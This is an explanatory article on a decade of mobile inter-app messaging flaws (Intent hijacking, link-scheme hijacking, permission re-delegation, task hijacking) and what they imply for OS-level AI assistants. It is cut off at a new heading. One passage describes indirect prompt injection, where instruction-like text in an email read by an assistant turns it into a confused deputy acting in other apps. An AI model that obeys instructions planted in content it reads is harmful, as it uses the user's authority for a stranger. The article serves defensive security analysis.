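# Lessons from mobile inter-app messaging flaws for OS-level AI agents

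## How do apps on a phone exchange requests, and how does an AI assistant join in?

Inter-app communication is how one app on a phone sends data or a request for action to another. A restaurant guide uses it to open a map, and a photo app uses it to send a picture by email. Android and iOS isolate apps from each other by default, so these exchanges go through channels that the operating system provides. The channels save developers a good deal of work, but hostile apps can attack them. Since 2011, security researchers have measured how apps intercept each other's messages, use each other's permissions and leak private data to one another.

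AI assistants have recently begun to carry requests between apps too. Google's Gemini on Android and Apple's Siri AI in iOS 27 can read from one app and act in another when a user asks in ordinary language. An OS-level assistant is one that the operating system gives this kind of access to several apps so that it can act for the user. It carries requests between the same apps that the earlier research examined, so the old flaws might return.

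### Sandboxes, permissions and Intents

Most of the early research concerned Android because it had the richest system for passing messages between apps, and so the most to attack. *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011) first describes Android's sandbox, which runs each app in its own process, under a user ID with few privileges, and by default lets it open only its own files. The sandbox is designed on the assumption that any app could be malicious. The paper gives the example of a phone with a trusted banking app and a free game, where the game must have no way to reach the bank account.

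An app needs a permission to do anything sensitive outside its sandbox. It lists the permissions it wants in its manifest, a configuration file that comes with the app. Android grants normal permissions automatically, but dangerous permissions need the user's approval. In 2011, users had to accept these at installation or go without the app; Android now asks at the time of use. A signature permission goes only to apps signed by the developer that defined it. Chin and colleagues also describe a level called SignatureOrSystem, which extends the signature rule to apps in the phone's system folder, where usually only the manufacturer can install them.

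Developers can also protect their own apps by requiring callers to hold a particular permission. How much this helps depends on the permission's level. Any app can obtain a normal permission, so a function that requires one is effectively open to every app. Requiring a signature permission instead keeps out apps from other developers.

What a caller reaches is never the app as a whole. It reaches a component, and Android has four types:

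- An activity is a screen that the user sees.
- A service works in the background, on a download for example.
- A broadcast receiver reacts to messages that go out to many apps at once.
- A content provider is a database in which an app keeps data and through which it can share that data with others.

Other apps can call a component only if it is exported. In 2011, Android developers exported a component either by setting a flag or by giving it an Intent filter, the manifest entry that describes which messages the component accepts. A developer who added a filter could therefore unintentionally open the component to every other app on the phone.

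The messages are called Intents. An Intent asks for an action and can carry data. Activities, services and broadcast receivers can receive Intents, while content providers have their own addresses. An explicit Intent names its recipient. An implicit Intent describes an action, and Android finds an app that claims to handle it. Chin and colleagues give the example of an address book that needs another app to draw a map when the user taps a contact's street address. If the address book sends an explicit Intent to Google Maps, Google Maps receives it. If it sends an implicit Intent asking for a map, any app that lists itself as a mapping app may answer, whether that is Yahoo! Maps, Bing Maps or an app the address book's developer has never heard of.

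Android delivers an implicit Intent by comparing its action, data type and category with the filters of the exported components on the phone. An image editor's filter might declare that it accepts the action "edit" for images of any format. To match, a filter must include everything the Intent contains, but it may list more. When several activities match, Android asks the user to pick one, unless the user has already set a default. When several services matched, Android in 2011 picked one at random.

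None of this shows that the recipient should receive the message. Chin and colleagues point out that Intent filters are not a security mechanism, because a component can claim to handle any action, whether or not it is suited to perform it. This allows Intent hijacking, in which an app receives a message meant for another app by claiming to handle it.

iOS also puts each app in a sandbox, but its channels between apps are narrower. An app can register a custom URL scheme, which is a prefix of its own for links, and another app can then open a link with that prefix to start the first app and pass it a little data. Apple does not reserve these prefixes, so two apps can claim the same one. Universal links, which Apple introduced in 2015, avoid the clash by tying an ordinary web address to an app through a file on the website's own server. Apps can also supply extensions, such as a keyboard or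 an entry in the share menu, that appear inside other apps. iOS runs an extension in a separate process and stands between the app that supplies it and the app that displays it. There is no general counterpart to the implicit Intent, with its open matching of any action to any app that claims it.

A message can reach the right program and still do harm. Norm Hardy named this problem in a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler was allowed to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the customers' billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output replaced the bills. The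 user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the request indicated whose authority the compiler was using.

A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its authority for someone who lacks it. On a phone, the deputy might be an app that has permission to send text messages and whose exported component will send one for any app that calls it. Security researchers call this form of the problem permission re-delegation.

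### AppFunctions

An OS-level assistant can act in other apps by calling functions that Android apps have registered for this purpose (AppFunctions), calling actions that apps on Apple's systems have declared (App Intents), or reading and tapping the screen as a person would (UI automation).

AppFunctions is a registry built into Android since version 16. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* likens it to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI agents find and use outside tools, except that here the tools are apps on the same phone. An app's developer declares a function, such as "create note", and describes in ordinary language what it does and what each parameter means. A software library turns these declarations into a file, which Android indexes. The assistant queries the index to learn which functions exist. When the user asks for something, the assistant selects a function,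 fills in the parameters and runs it.

One of Google's examples shows the process across two apps. A user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function with a query such as "Lisa noodle recipe", and the app returns summaries of the matching messages. The assistant picks out the ingredients and passes them as a list of text items to a function of the shopping-list app, which returns the updated list. The two apps never communicate directly, and only the assistant connects them.

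A caller needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to discover or run functions. Google names agents, apps and assistants like Gemini as possible callers, but the overview does not specify what an app must do to obtain the permission. This matters less for now because Google treats the feature as experimental and lets only a limited number of apps and system agents use the entire pipeline. Once Google lifts that limit, how well the permission protects functions will depend largely on how hard it is to get. In 2011, a component behind a normal permission was effectively open because apps could get that permission so easily.

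Some of these features are already available to users. In February 2026, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) described Gemini fetching pictures from Samsung's Gallery app through AppFunctions on the Galaxy S26, and reported that Gemini could already automate calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers. Other developers can write and test functions, but as of May 2026 only trusted testers in a private preview could connect them to Gemini. The library was still in alpha on 21 November, when *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API* (O'Reilly, 2026) used it to give a bike-sharing app its own agent. That agent uses only functions in the app's own package, so it passes nothing between apps.

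Google is also building connections that do not depend on this registry. It encourages developers to offer remote MCP servers, through which an agent connects to a company's backend instead of the app on the phone. On 28 October, it opened a preview of a Connected Apps Platform for Gemini and Google Search (Diaz, 2026, *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*).

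### App Intents and Siri AI

Apple's App Intents have little in common with Android's Intents except the name. An Android Intent is a message from one component to another, whereas an App Intent is an action that an app makes available to the system. Apple's *App Intents* gives the example of a music app, which might declare its songs and albums as "entities" and declare an app intent that plays them. When the developer compiles the app, the compiler generates the information that Siri and other system features need to find and use these actions. This resembles AppFunctions, in that apps declare their actions, the system keeps track of them, and the assistant chooses which to use.

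Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June as a rebuilt Siri that can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen and take actions across apps. It was released with iOS 27 in the week of 17 September, judging by the date of Christoffel (2026), *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, and is still in beta. On the iPhone, it requires a 15 Pro or later model. Apple did not release it in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. In a review of the release, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found the underlying models weaker than the competition, but saw a real advantage in Siri AI's ability to act on, and retrieve data from, the apps people use every day, including apps from other companies.

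At launch, Siri AI worked only with a restricted set of app domains, for which Apple had defined schemas in advance, and it could not use app actions that fell outside them. On 3 November Apple announced a Developer Preview, in the test versions of iOS 27.3 and its related operating systems, that removes this restriction. Siri AI will now work with any custom App Intent that the developer integrates, according to Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*. In Apple's example, a user asks Siri to send a favorite pair of sneakers to a partner in a messaging app. Siri finds the sneakers in a shopping app, looks up the partner in Contacts and passes the item to the messaging app, much as in the noodle recipe example. Ordinary users will have to wait for most of this. Developers can test their integrations internally now, and App Store submissions open in spring, according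 to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*.

Two features in the preview can affect which app Siri AI sends a request to. Apps can now include "skills", text files that guide Siri through complex requests. A skill can specify which action to use for each step, in what order, how to resolve an ambiguity and what to avoid, and Siri reads it while carrying out the request. In many cases, users also no longer have to name the app. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes the journalist Benjamin Mayo's example of someone who asks Siri to change the address of a ride in progress. Siri applies the request to whichever app is currently showing the ride on the screen.

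### Working the screen

AppFunctions and App Intents work only if an app's developer has declared actions for them, and most developers haven't. UI automation appeals to assistant makers because it works without these declarations.

Google's version, a framework described in *Android Computer Control*, is available only to an assistant that the phone's manufacturer has preloaded. The assistant must also hold a privileged permission, much as SignatureOrSystem once reserved certain powers for preinstalled apps. It requests a session covering up to six apps, and Android allows one session at a time. The first time the assistant tries to operate a particular app, Android shows a dialog asking the user for permission. If the user agrees, Android runs the app on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes a screenshot, infers what to do next, sends a tap, a swipe or some text, and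 then takes another screenshot. It can hand control back to the user, for instance to confirm a payment.

Siddiqui (2026) tried this in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* by asking Gemini to order a meal through Zomato, an Indian food-delivery app. Gemini first had to get out of a screen about dark mode. It then searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the right portion size and put it in the cart with a free dessert. It left the payment to Siddiqui.

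The feature began in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. By 12 November, the list that Google sends to phones running the stable version of Android 17 held 114 apps, eight more than two days before. (The 134 in the article's title includes 20 entries that appear only on a test version of Android.) Each entry pairs an app's package name with its signing certificate, so an impostor using a listed app's name does not qualify. Gemini cannot operate unlisted apps, so it can order through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy. It also cannot yet operate Microsoft Word and Outlook, although both are on the list.

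The service is still in beta and limited to adults. In November, Google extended it to the United Kingdom, India and Japan on the Pixel 10, the Pixel 11 and the Galaxy S26 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). Gemini Intelligence, Google's wider set of features, also came to the Motorola Signature 27 that month (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). The same round of updates added a grocery-list integration with Google Keep, a note-taking app (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*). Owners of a recent Pixel can therefore already do something close to the noodle recipe example, whichever route Gemini takes to the list.

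Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that developers are in control when they use AppFunctions, but that the preloaded assistant is in control when it works through the screen. An Android component that receives an Intent can require the caller to hold a permission. Simulated taps arrive through the interface meant for the user's own fingers, and the design suggests that the app can't apply that permission check to them. The remaining checks belong to the system, which requires the assistant to hold a privileged permission and shows the user a dialog, and to Google, which keeps a list of apps.

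An app can refuse service to an assistant on its own, and several apps in China did. In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant named after its chatbot Doubao, on a Nubia handset made by ZTE. The assistant had system-level access and operated other companies' apps through the screen, with the users' agreement but not the apps'. Within days users found that WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, was interrupting their logins when the assistant operated it, and there were reports of similar trouble with Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay. ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and soon restricted its use in banking and payment apps and in some games. Security and commercial rivalry are hard to separate in this episode, because an agent that shops for the user also skips the app's advertising.

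### The assistant in the Intent system's place

With Android's older tools, the noodle recipe errand would go roughly as follows. The user opens Lisa's email, selects the ingredients and presses "share". The email app sends an implicit Intent containing the selected text. Android shows a menu of apps that accept text, and the user taps the shopping list. The user has chosen both the content and the recipient, but could only choose a recipient from the apps that Android's rules matched.

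The assistant takes over nearly all of this. It decides which email the user means, which lines in it are ingredients and which app on the phone is the shopping list. It takes the Intent system's place between the sending app and the receiving app, but it also writes the message, composing the parameters from what it has read, whereas Android routed whatever the sending app had put into an Intent.

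The operating system still delivers the request. Android identifies an AppFunction by the app's package name and an identifier for the function, so the system handles the call much like an explicit Intent, with a named recipient and no guessing. The assistant has already done the guessing by the time it turns the user's sentence into a choice of function. The user's request is often as implicit as the address book's request for a map, since phrases like "my shopping list" and "the ride address" don't name an app.

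The two systems resolve such vague requests in very different ways. Anyone who reads the manifests of the apps on a phone can work out which apps are eligible for a given Intent, and the same manifests always give the same answer. A language model's choice depends on how the user phrases the request, how developers describe their functions and, in Siri's case, the skills that apps supply. Like Intent filters, these descriptions are developers' claims about their own apps. A misleading filter could draw requests away from the proper app, but experiments are needed to show whether a misleading description can do the same.

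The assistant also differs in its authority. Android could match an Intent to an app without opening Lisa's email, but the assistant has to read the email, and it can also write to the shopping list and to whatever else the user has connected. Like Hardy's compiler, it has its own rights and takes input from people who do not share them. Lisa can put any text in an email. If one of her sentences reads like an instruction and the assistant follows it, that is indirect prompt injection, and the assistant has become a confused deputy. The shopping-list app would be unable to detect this, because in Google's sample code its function receives the ingredients as plain text, with nothing to distinguish an item the user asked for from one that Lisa slipped in.

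## How could one app receive a message meant for another?

Android delivers an implicit Intent to an app whose filter matches it, and any developer can write a matching filter. In 2011, Chin and colleagues found that what a hostile app already on the phone could gain from this depended on whether the message was sent to many apps at once, to a screen or to a background service.

### What a false claim could gain

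Broadcasts are the easiest messages to steal. Android delivers a public broadcast to every receiver whose filter matches, so an app with a broad enough filter can read every public broadcast without the sender or the user noticing. Chin and colleagues call this broadcast theft. "Sticky" broadcasts stay available after delivery, which gives an eavesdropper more time to read them. "Ordered" broadcasts go to one receiver at a time, in order of the priority each one sets for itself. A hostile app with a high priority can read the message first and then stop it, or change the result that later receivers and the sender get.

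In activity hijacking, a hostile screen opens in place of the one the sender meant. Suppose the donate button in a charity's app sends an implicit Intent to open a payment screen. If a hostile app supplies that screen, the user types the payment details into it. Android at the time did not show which app a screen belonged to, so the imitation only had to look right. The user can prevent this by picking the right app from Android's menu, but the hostile app can appear there under a misleading name. It can also work as something useful, such as a browser, so that the user sets it as the default and the menu stops appearing.

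Service hijacking could go unnoticed because no menu appears when an app connects to a service. The hostile service can take the data and send a false response, claiming to have done what the sender asked when it has done nothing. Activity hijacking can also lead to a false response, since some activities return a result to the app that opened them. The sender may then act on an invented answer.

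An app that intercepts an Intent can gain permissions as well as data. The sender may have attached permission to read or change particular records in its content provider, which the recipient could not otherwise open. A pending Intent, which one app creates and another sends later, keeps the permissions of the app that created it, so a hostile app that obtains one can use those permissions.

All these attacks are possible because Android accepts any app's claim to handle an action. The sender of a broadcast could require recipients to hold a permission, but Android offered no such option for Intents sent to activities and services, so the sure way to protect those Intents was to name the recipient.

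### How many of ComDroid's warnings were real

Chin and colleagues built ComDroid, a tool that looks for these weaknesses by static analysis, which examines an app's code without running it. ComDroid follows each Intent from where the app creates it to where the app sends it. It issues a warning if the Intent names no recipient and no strong permission protects it. It also issues warnings about components that other apps can call.

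They ran it on 100 popular apps from the Android Market, half paid and half free. It produced 1,414 warnings, 1,013 of them about Intents that the apps sent. At least one warning for activity hijacking appeared in 97% of the apps, at least one for broadcast theft in 44%, and at least one for service hijacking in 19%. But on average, 27.7% of the Intents that opened a screen were vulnerable to hijacking.

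To find out how many warnings were real, the researchers picked 20 of the 100 apps at random and checked all 181 of their warnings by hand. They read the disassembled code, used the apps and, where necessary, wrote attack code. They found 34 exploitable vulnerabilities in 12 of the 20 apps, which means about 19% of the warnings were correct. Another 16 warnings came from programming mistakes that were not vulnerabilities. The researchers could not classify 25 warnings because they did not know what the developer had intended. The remaining 106 were false alarms, although in 100 of these an attack was possible but would only have annoyed the user, for example by turning on a flashlight.

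Of the 34 vulnerabilities, 19 let a hostile app intercept a message, and 15 let it send the vulnerable app a forged one. Sixteen of the 19 were activity hijacking, and 14 of those worked only if the attacker tricked the user. The other five interception flaws across the 20 apps needed no mistake by the user. The 97% is a poor guide to the danger because it comes from a type of warning that was right only about 15% of the time.

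Many of the mistakes involved messages that never needed to leave the app. Android used Intents both within apps and between them, and developers often invented an action with their app's name in it and assumed that only their own component would receive the message. Nationwide Bus, an app with arrival times for Korean cities, broadcast bus information to itself this way, so any other app could receive the information, which revealed something about where the user was.

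More careful developers also made mistakes. Chin and colleagues reviewed ten popular financial and commercial apps and found them generally well secured, but four had vulnerabilities. One app opened a bank's login page by sending an implicit Intent that any browser could handle.

### Links from the web into apps

Custom link schemes have the same weakness as Intent filters, although web browsers already had a remedy for it. When a web page sends a message to another site through the browser's standard channel, it can specify which site should receive it. The browser delivers the message only to that site and identifies the sender. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2013), in *Unauthorized Origin Crossing on Mobile Platforms*, found nothing comparable on Android or iOS. They examined the Facebook, Dropbox, Google Plus and Yelp apps, along with the software kits that Facebook and Dropbox gave to other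 developers, and built working attacks on the five weaknesses they found. Because they picked a few prominent apps, their results show that experienced developers made these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes were.

One of the five let a hostile app intercept another app's Facebook access token, the secret that lets an app use someone's Facebook account. Facebook's server returned these tokens in a link with a custom scheme that only Facebook's own app was supposed to process. No legitimate app had registered the scheme, so a hostile app could claim it and receive another app's token through the browser. The server could not specify which app should get the link. Facebook learned of the problem in September 2012. By January 2013 it had taken steps to get popular app stores to block apps that claimed the scheme, and in March it planned to abandon the scheme in its next major release.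 It could not do so immediately because all of its software kits depended on the scheme.

In most of the other cases, the recipient lacked information. The Dropbox and Facebook apps on Android set aside an incoming request while the user logged in, then carried it out as if it were their own, which gave outsiders access to screens the developers had kept private. Dropbox's app also attached the user's credentials to a request without checking that the address belonged to Dropbox. On iOS, Facebook's app could turn a link on a hostile web page into a command to another app.

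A web page could also give such commands more directly. If an iPhone user opened a hostile page inside the Google Plus app, the page could connect PlainText, a text editor, to the attacker's Dropbox account, where PlainText would then save the user's writing. The attack required no hostile app on the phone. PlainText received the command as if the Google Plus app had sent it.

Even an app that checked the sender could misidentify it. Facebook's app used iOS to check which app had called it, but iOS identified the caller as Yelp whether the request came from the Yelp app itself or from a web page displayed in it. A stranger who posted a link on Yelp could therefore get the same access to a user's Facebook account as Yelp had.

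Dropbox changed its apps and software kits to fix the account-linking flaw, and Facebook restricted the kinds of links that pages inside its app could open. Google had not acted by the time of publication. Wang and colleagues argued that such flaws should be fixed in the operating system, which can identify where each message comes from. Their Android prototype, Morbs, labels messages with their origin and lets developers list the senders and recipients they accept. It stopped all the attacks they had built and slowed the system by less than 1%.

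### First come or last come on Apple's systems

An app can also claim a scheme that a legitimate app is already using. *Cracking App Isolation on Apple* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this on iOS and OS X (now macOS). Apple reserved some schemes for its own apps and let the user reassign a few others, such as ordinary web links. When two apps claimed any other scheme, the system chose between them without asking the user. OS X gave the scheme to the first app to register it, and iOS gave it to the last. On an iPhone, a hostile app installed after the real one could therefore take over the scheme.

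The researchers built an iOS app that received the Facebook token meant for Pinterest. The app then passed the token on to Pinterest, so the login succeeded and the user had no reason to suspect anything. Apple's reviewers approved all of the researchers' iPhone and Mac attack apps, and the researchers removed them from the stores immediately afterwards.

Developers needed to check both the sender and the recipient of a link, but each system supported only one of these checks. On OS X, an app could look up the recipient before sending a link, while on iOS, the recipient could identify the sender. Apple had not told developers to make either check, and none of the apps that the researchers scanned made the one available on iOS.

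Other channels used by Mac apps had the same defect. The browser extension for the password manager 1Password sent passwords to the main app through a network port on the same computer. If a hostile app took the port before 1Password did, it received the passwords instead. OS X stores passwords in the keychain, where an app could save a user's password in an entry that a hostile app could also read.

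Xing and colleagues also wrote a scanner that looks for apps that use such channels without checking the other party. They collected 1,612 free Mac apps and 200 popular iOS apps. For each channel, they scanned the apps that used it, except for schemes on the Mac, where they scanned a random 200 of those apps. They then tested 20 of the flagged apps by hand.

| Channel | Apps using it | Flagged by the scanner | Exploitable when tested by hand |
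|---|---|---|---|
| Custom schemes, iOS | 138 of 200 | 106 of 138 | 20 of 20 |
| Custom schemes, OS X | 982 of 1,612 | 132 of 200 | 20 of 20 |
| Keychain | 198 of 1,612 | 198 of 198 | 18 of 20 |
| NSConnection, for sharing objects between apps | 58 of 1,612 | 58 of 58 | 20 of 20 |
| Apps' private folders, OS X | 468 of 1,612 | 468 of 468 | 20 of 20 |

Of 100 of these warnings, 98 were confirmed, a far higher rate than ComDroid's. Part of the difference is probably that Chin and colleagues dismissed an attack that worked but did no real harm, whereas Xing and colleagues recorded whether an attack was possible. Apple was slow to fix at least one of the flaws. It had known about the keychain problem since October 2014, but OS X 10.10.3 was still vulnerable the following year.

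### Android's links, verified and unverified

Android asks the user to choose when two apps claim the same scheme, so Xing and colleagues thought it was safe from this kind of scheme hijacking. Liu, Wang and colleagues were less confident in *Measuring the Insecurity of Mobile Deep Links of Android* (2017), because Android does not ask if the hostile app is installed without the real one, or if the user has already made the hostile app the default.

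Google introduced a safer kind of link, called App Links, with Android 6.0 in October 2015. App Links work like Apple's universal links, with a file on the website that confirms an app's claim to a web address. To measure how many developers used this protection, Liu and colleagues collected about 165,000 of the most popular free apps on Google Play in August 2016. Of the 8,878 apps that claimed web addresses, only 415 had turned verification on, and only 194 (2.2% of the 8,878) passed it in January 2017. Most of the apps that failed verification had no file on the website. Amazon's music app failed because the file on Amazon's site did not list it. When the researchers checked again in May, 192 apps passed.

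Android developers had little reason to verify their links, because unverified links still worked. Android let the user choose whether to open them in the app or in the browser, while iOS would not open an unverified link in an app. This difference probably explains why, among about a million web domains, 12,570 had the file for iOS and only 1,833 had the one for Android.

When Android asked which app should open a link and the user chose to always use a particular app, Android applied that choice to every other unverified web address the app had claimed. A recipe app that had also claimed a bank's address could therefore receive the bank's links once the user had chosen it for recipe links. The researchers confirmed this on Android 6.0.1 and 7.1.1 with an app that hijacked links to one researcher's blog. They reported the flaw to Google in February 2017 and were still waiting for a further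 response in June.

When verification fails, Android has not tied the address to one app, so another app may claim it too. Liu and colleagues concluded that App Links had made matters worse, because apps could now claim addresses that were already common on the web. Of the million most popular websites, 45.6% had at least one link on the home page that matched a disputed claim to a web address, compared with 0.5% for custom schemes. These figures measure how often people come across such links. A hijacking would still require a hostile app on the phone and, in most cases, a user who chose it over the browser.

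### Taking another app's place on the screen

A hostile app can also appear in another app's place without receiving any message meant for that app. Android groups the screens a user visits while doing one job into a task, which can contain screens from several apps. A developer can declare which task a screen prefers to join and can enter any name, including that of another company's app. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Towards Discovering and Understanding Task Hijacking in Android* how a hostile app could use this and related settings. For example, when the user tapped the icon of a bank's app, Android could show a fake login screen as part of the bank's task.

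They built working attacks for Android 3, 4 and 5.0. The attacks could imitate other apps, stop the user from uninstalling an app, or lock the user out of chosen apps. On Android 5.0, the attacks could also monitor which screens the user visited. Most of them worked against every app on the phone, including Android's Settings app.

One attack did depend on how the victim's app behaved. It used the back button to bring the user to a fake screen after a visit to another app, such as a video player. The researchers ran a static analysis of 10,985 apps, each with more than a million installs, and it flagged 93.9% of them for sending an unprotected implicit Intent that another app's screen could answer. This condition is close to the one behind ComDroid's 97%. The 93.9% is therefore the share of apps the attack could reach if the user had also installed a hostile app and, in the simplest version,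 chose it from the menu.

### Evidence of real use

None of these studies counted malware that used the flaws, and the attacks they describe in detail were mostly the researchers' own. Chin and colleagues cited real spyware, including an app that posed as a tip calculator while forwarding the user's text messages, as a reason to expect hostile apps on people's phones. They did not report that this spyware hijacked Intents.

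The links Liu and colleagues collected come closer to evidence of real use. They looked for apps on Google Play that claimed a link belonging to another specific app, and excluded schemes that many apps share for good reasons, such as those for opening files. They found 893 apps in conflicts over custom schemes and 1,593 in conflicts over web addresses, but these totals include both the apps that made false claims and their victims.

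Some of the cases look deliberate. QatarTaxi claimed all the links of its larger competitor Careem and used them to open its own home screen. Other apps offered to redirect web links to the right app, and so received addresses that could include a user's login session. One, AppRedirect, logged every address it received. Other conflicts were accidents. Citibank's app and six unrelated apps had all chosen "deeplink" as their scheme. Liu and colleagues call many of the conflicts malicious, but the manifest alone isn't enough to determine why an app claimed a link, and they do not report that anyone lost money or an account.

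Ren and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they surveyed 6.8 million apps from Google Play and 12 other stores. They found 3,293 apps that declared a preference to run in another app's task. Some of those they examined more closely were "plug-in" apps that did this openly, such as a call recorder that placed its buttons over the phone app's screen. In a reply published in eTeknix's *New Android Vulnerability Affects Everything on the Device* (2015), Google's press office called the work "theoretical research" and pointed to Android's existing defenses against harmful apps.

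Task hijacking later became known as StrandHogg. Guardsquare's *Android task hijacking* lists Android versions before 11 as vulnerable to it, and versions before 10 as vulnerable to a variant called StrandHogg 2.0. In December 2019 Promon, the Norwegian security company that coined the name, reported that malicious apps, including banking trojans, were already using the flaw. The evidence for stolen Intents and links is limited to working demonstrations and some store apps with doubtful claims, and how often criminals used these attacks is unknown.

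### Why the system believed the claim

Developers set the intent filters, broadcast priorities, link schemes and task names for their own apps. Android or Apple's system used each of these to decide where a message or screen should go, without checking whether the app was entitled to what it claimed. Xing and colleagues place their findings in an older class of flaw called unverified ownership, in which a program relies on a resource without checking who owns it.

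iOS can't easily check by itself whether an app should be using a scheme such as "yelp", because it has no information about which company has a right to that scheme. The developers know, but iOS has to give them a way to state it and then enforce it. Web addresses are easier to check because each one already has an owner who can vouch for an app.

Explicit Intents would have prevented leaks of messages that apps sent to their own components. But a sender can't use them if it doesn't know which suitable apps the user has installed. The user or the system then has to choose among the apps that claim they can handle the message. Android often left that choice to the user, who had little information beyond the names in a menu. With an assistant, a language model increasingly makes the choice, and separate tests are needed to show whether other apps can intercept the assistant's requests by making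 false claims.

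## How could an app use a permission it did not have?

A hostile app can do harm by sending forged messages as well as by intercepting real ones. Forgery is most dangerous when the recipient has a permission that the sender lacks, because the recipient may then do something that Android would block the sender from doing.

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studied this form of the confused deputy problem. It defines permission re-delegation as an app using its user-granted permission on behalf of a less privileged app, without the user's involvement. Someone who refuses to let a game send text messages expects that the game can't send any, but they pay the same for messages the game gets another app to send. The definition excludes apps that pass on private data they had already collected for their own purposes.

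Felt and colleagues give three ways an app becomes such a deputy. The developer may expose an internal function by accident, or expose one on purpose that an attacker then calls in a situation the developer did not foresee. The developer may also try to share only part of the app's power and get the limits wrong. For instance, an app might offer to send texts for other apps only to the user's own contacts, but fail to check the number properly.

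### Android's own apps in 2011

The Settings app on Android 2.2 is a clear example. When the user pressed the Wi-Fi button, the screen sent a message to a broadcast receiver in the same app, and the receiver turned Wi-Fi on or off. Bluetooth and GPS worked the same way. An app normally needed a dangerous permission to switch any of these, but the receiver accepted the message from any app, so an app with no permissions could switch all three. The developers of Settings seem to have assumed that only their own screen would send the message, much as the developers of Nationwide Bus assumed that only their own component would receive one.

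Desk Clock is closer to the second case. It had a public service that let other apps play an alarm, which is a reasonable feature for a clock. But if an app requested an alarm with no end time, the phone would ring, vibrate and stay awake until the user killed the clock's process.

Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in the Android Market and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it requested dangerous or signature permissions and also had a service or broadcast receiver that any app could call. They left out activities because they were looking for attacks the user would not see. By this measure, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

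An at-risk app is not necessarily vulnerable, since its public component may never use the protected function. The component may also check the caller's permissions in code, which would not appear in the manifest. But of 50 randomly chosen apps with public components, only one used such a check to protect a service or receiver.

The researchers looked for actual vulnerabilities only in the core apps, so it is unknown how many of the other 309 at-risk apps had them. They traced paths through the code from public components to protected system functions, then built an attack for each path that looked promising. They found 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 core apps. All the attacks worked on every Android 2.2 phone and ran in the background with no visible sign. The true number of vulnerabilities was probably higher, because the tool could not follow some common programming structures and Android's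 permission documentation was incomplete. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

These were Android's own core apps, so inexperience is a weak explanation. Felt and colleagues argue that a deputy's developer has little reason to guard against misuse by other apps, because the developer suffers no harm from it. They therefore proposed IPC Inspection, a defense that does not depend on developers. When an app receives a message from a less privileged app, the system reduces the recipient's permissions.

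### What manufacturers added

Phone manufacturers add many apps to Android and often give them powers that no downloaded app can get. Also in 2011, Grace, Zhou and colleagues, in *Detecting Capability Leaks in Android-based Smartphones*, examined the software on eight phones from HTC, Motorola, Samsung and Google. They chose 13 permissions with a high potential for abuse and looked for pre-installed apps that let another app use one of these permissions without requesting it. Eleven of the 13 leaked, eight of them on the HTC EVO 4G alone. On the affected phones, an app without permissions could send texts to premium numbers, record conversations, find the user's location or erase the user's data.

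The erasure flaw on Samsung's Epic 4G existed even though Samsung had built in a confirmation. A pre-installed app asked whether the user really wanted to reset the phone. When the user agreed, the app broadcast a message, and another part of the same app received it and erased the data. Any other app could trigger the erasure by sending that message itself, because nothing tied the message to a user who had seen the confirmation screen.

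Most of the leaks involved functions that needed some information from the caller. For example, HTC had added a service to its messaging app so that its other apps could easily send texts. The service checked that a request contained a phone number and some text, but not whether the app making the request had permission to send texts.

Grace and colleagues call these explicit leaks, as distinct from implicit leaks, which involve no call to another app. Android let apps signed by the same developer share a user ID, which pooled their permissions. The messaging app on HTC's Wildfire S could therefore dial numbers without having requested permission to make calls. Implicit leaks make an app's list of permissions misleading, though they don't give access to other developers' apps.

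Google's Nexus One and Nexus S each had only one minor leak, in a text-to-speech app that other apps could trick into removing one particular companion app. Motorola's Droid, which ran software close to Google's version of Android, had the same single leak. Phones with more pre-installed apps tended to leak more permissions, but there were exceptions. Motorola's Droid X had 161 apps and explicitly leaked four permissions, while HTC's Legend had 125 and leaked six. The manufacturers' additions caused most of the leaks, but eight phones are too few to conclude much more. Motorola and Google confirmed the flaws on their phones. HTC and Samsung were slow to respond, so the researchers confirmed the explicit leaks on those phones with their own test app.

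### Delegation that is meant to happen

Apps often use their permissions legitimately on behalf of other apps. A browser that finds a phone number on a web page can pass it to the phone app, which has permission to make calls. If the phone app displays the number and waits for the user to press the call button, the user is involved, so this is not re-delegation as Felt and colleagues define it. If the phone app also carried out a reset code sent by the browser without waiting for the user, that would be re-delegation. Both cases involve a path from an outside message to a protected function, so an analysis that looks only for such paths will report both.

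Telling deliberate sharing from a mistake requires working out what the developer meant to share. Comparing the app with others that do the same job gives a rough answer. If most phone apps place calls on request and only one will also reset the phone, the reset is probably a mistake. The app's store description can also help, since a camera app has more reason to take pictures for other apps than a calculator does. However, a mistake that many similar apps share will look normal, and a software library can spread the same mistake to many apps at once.

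### A message inside another message

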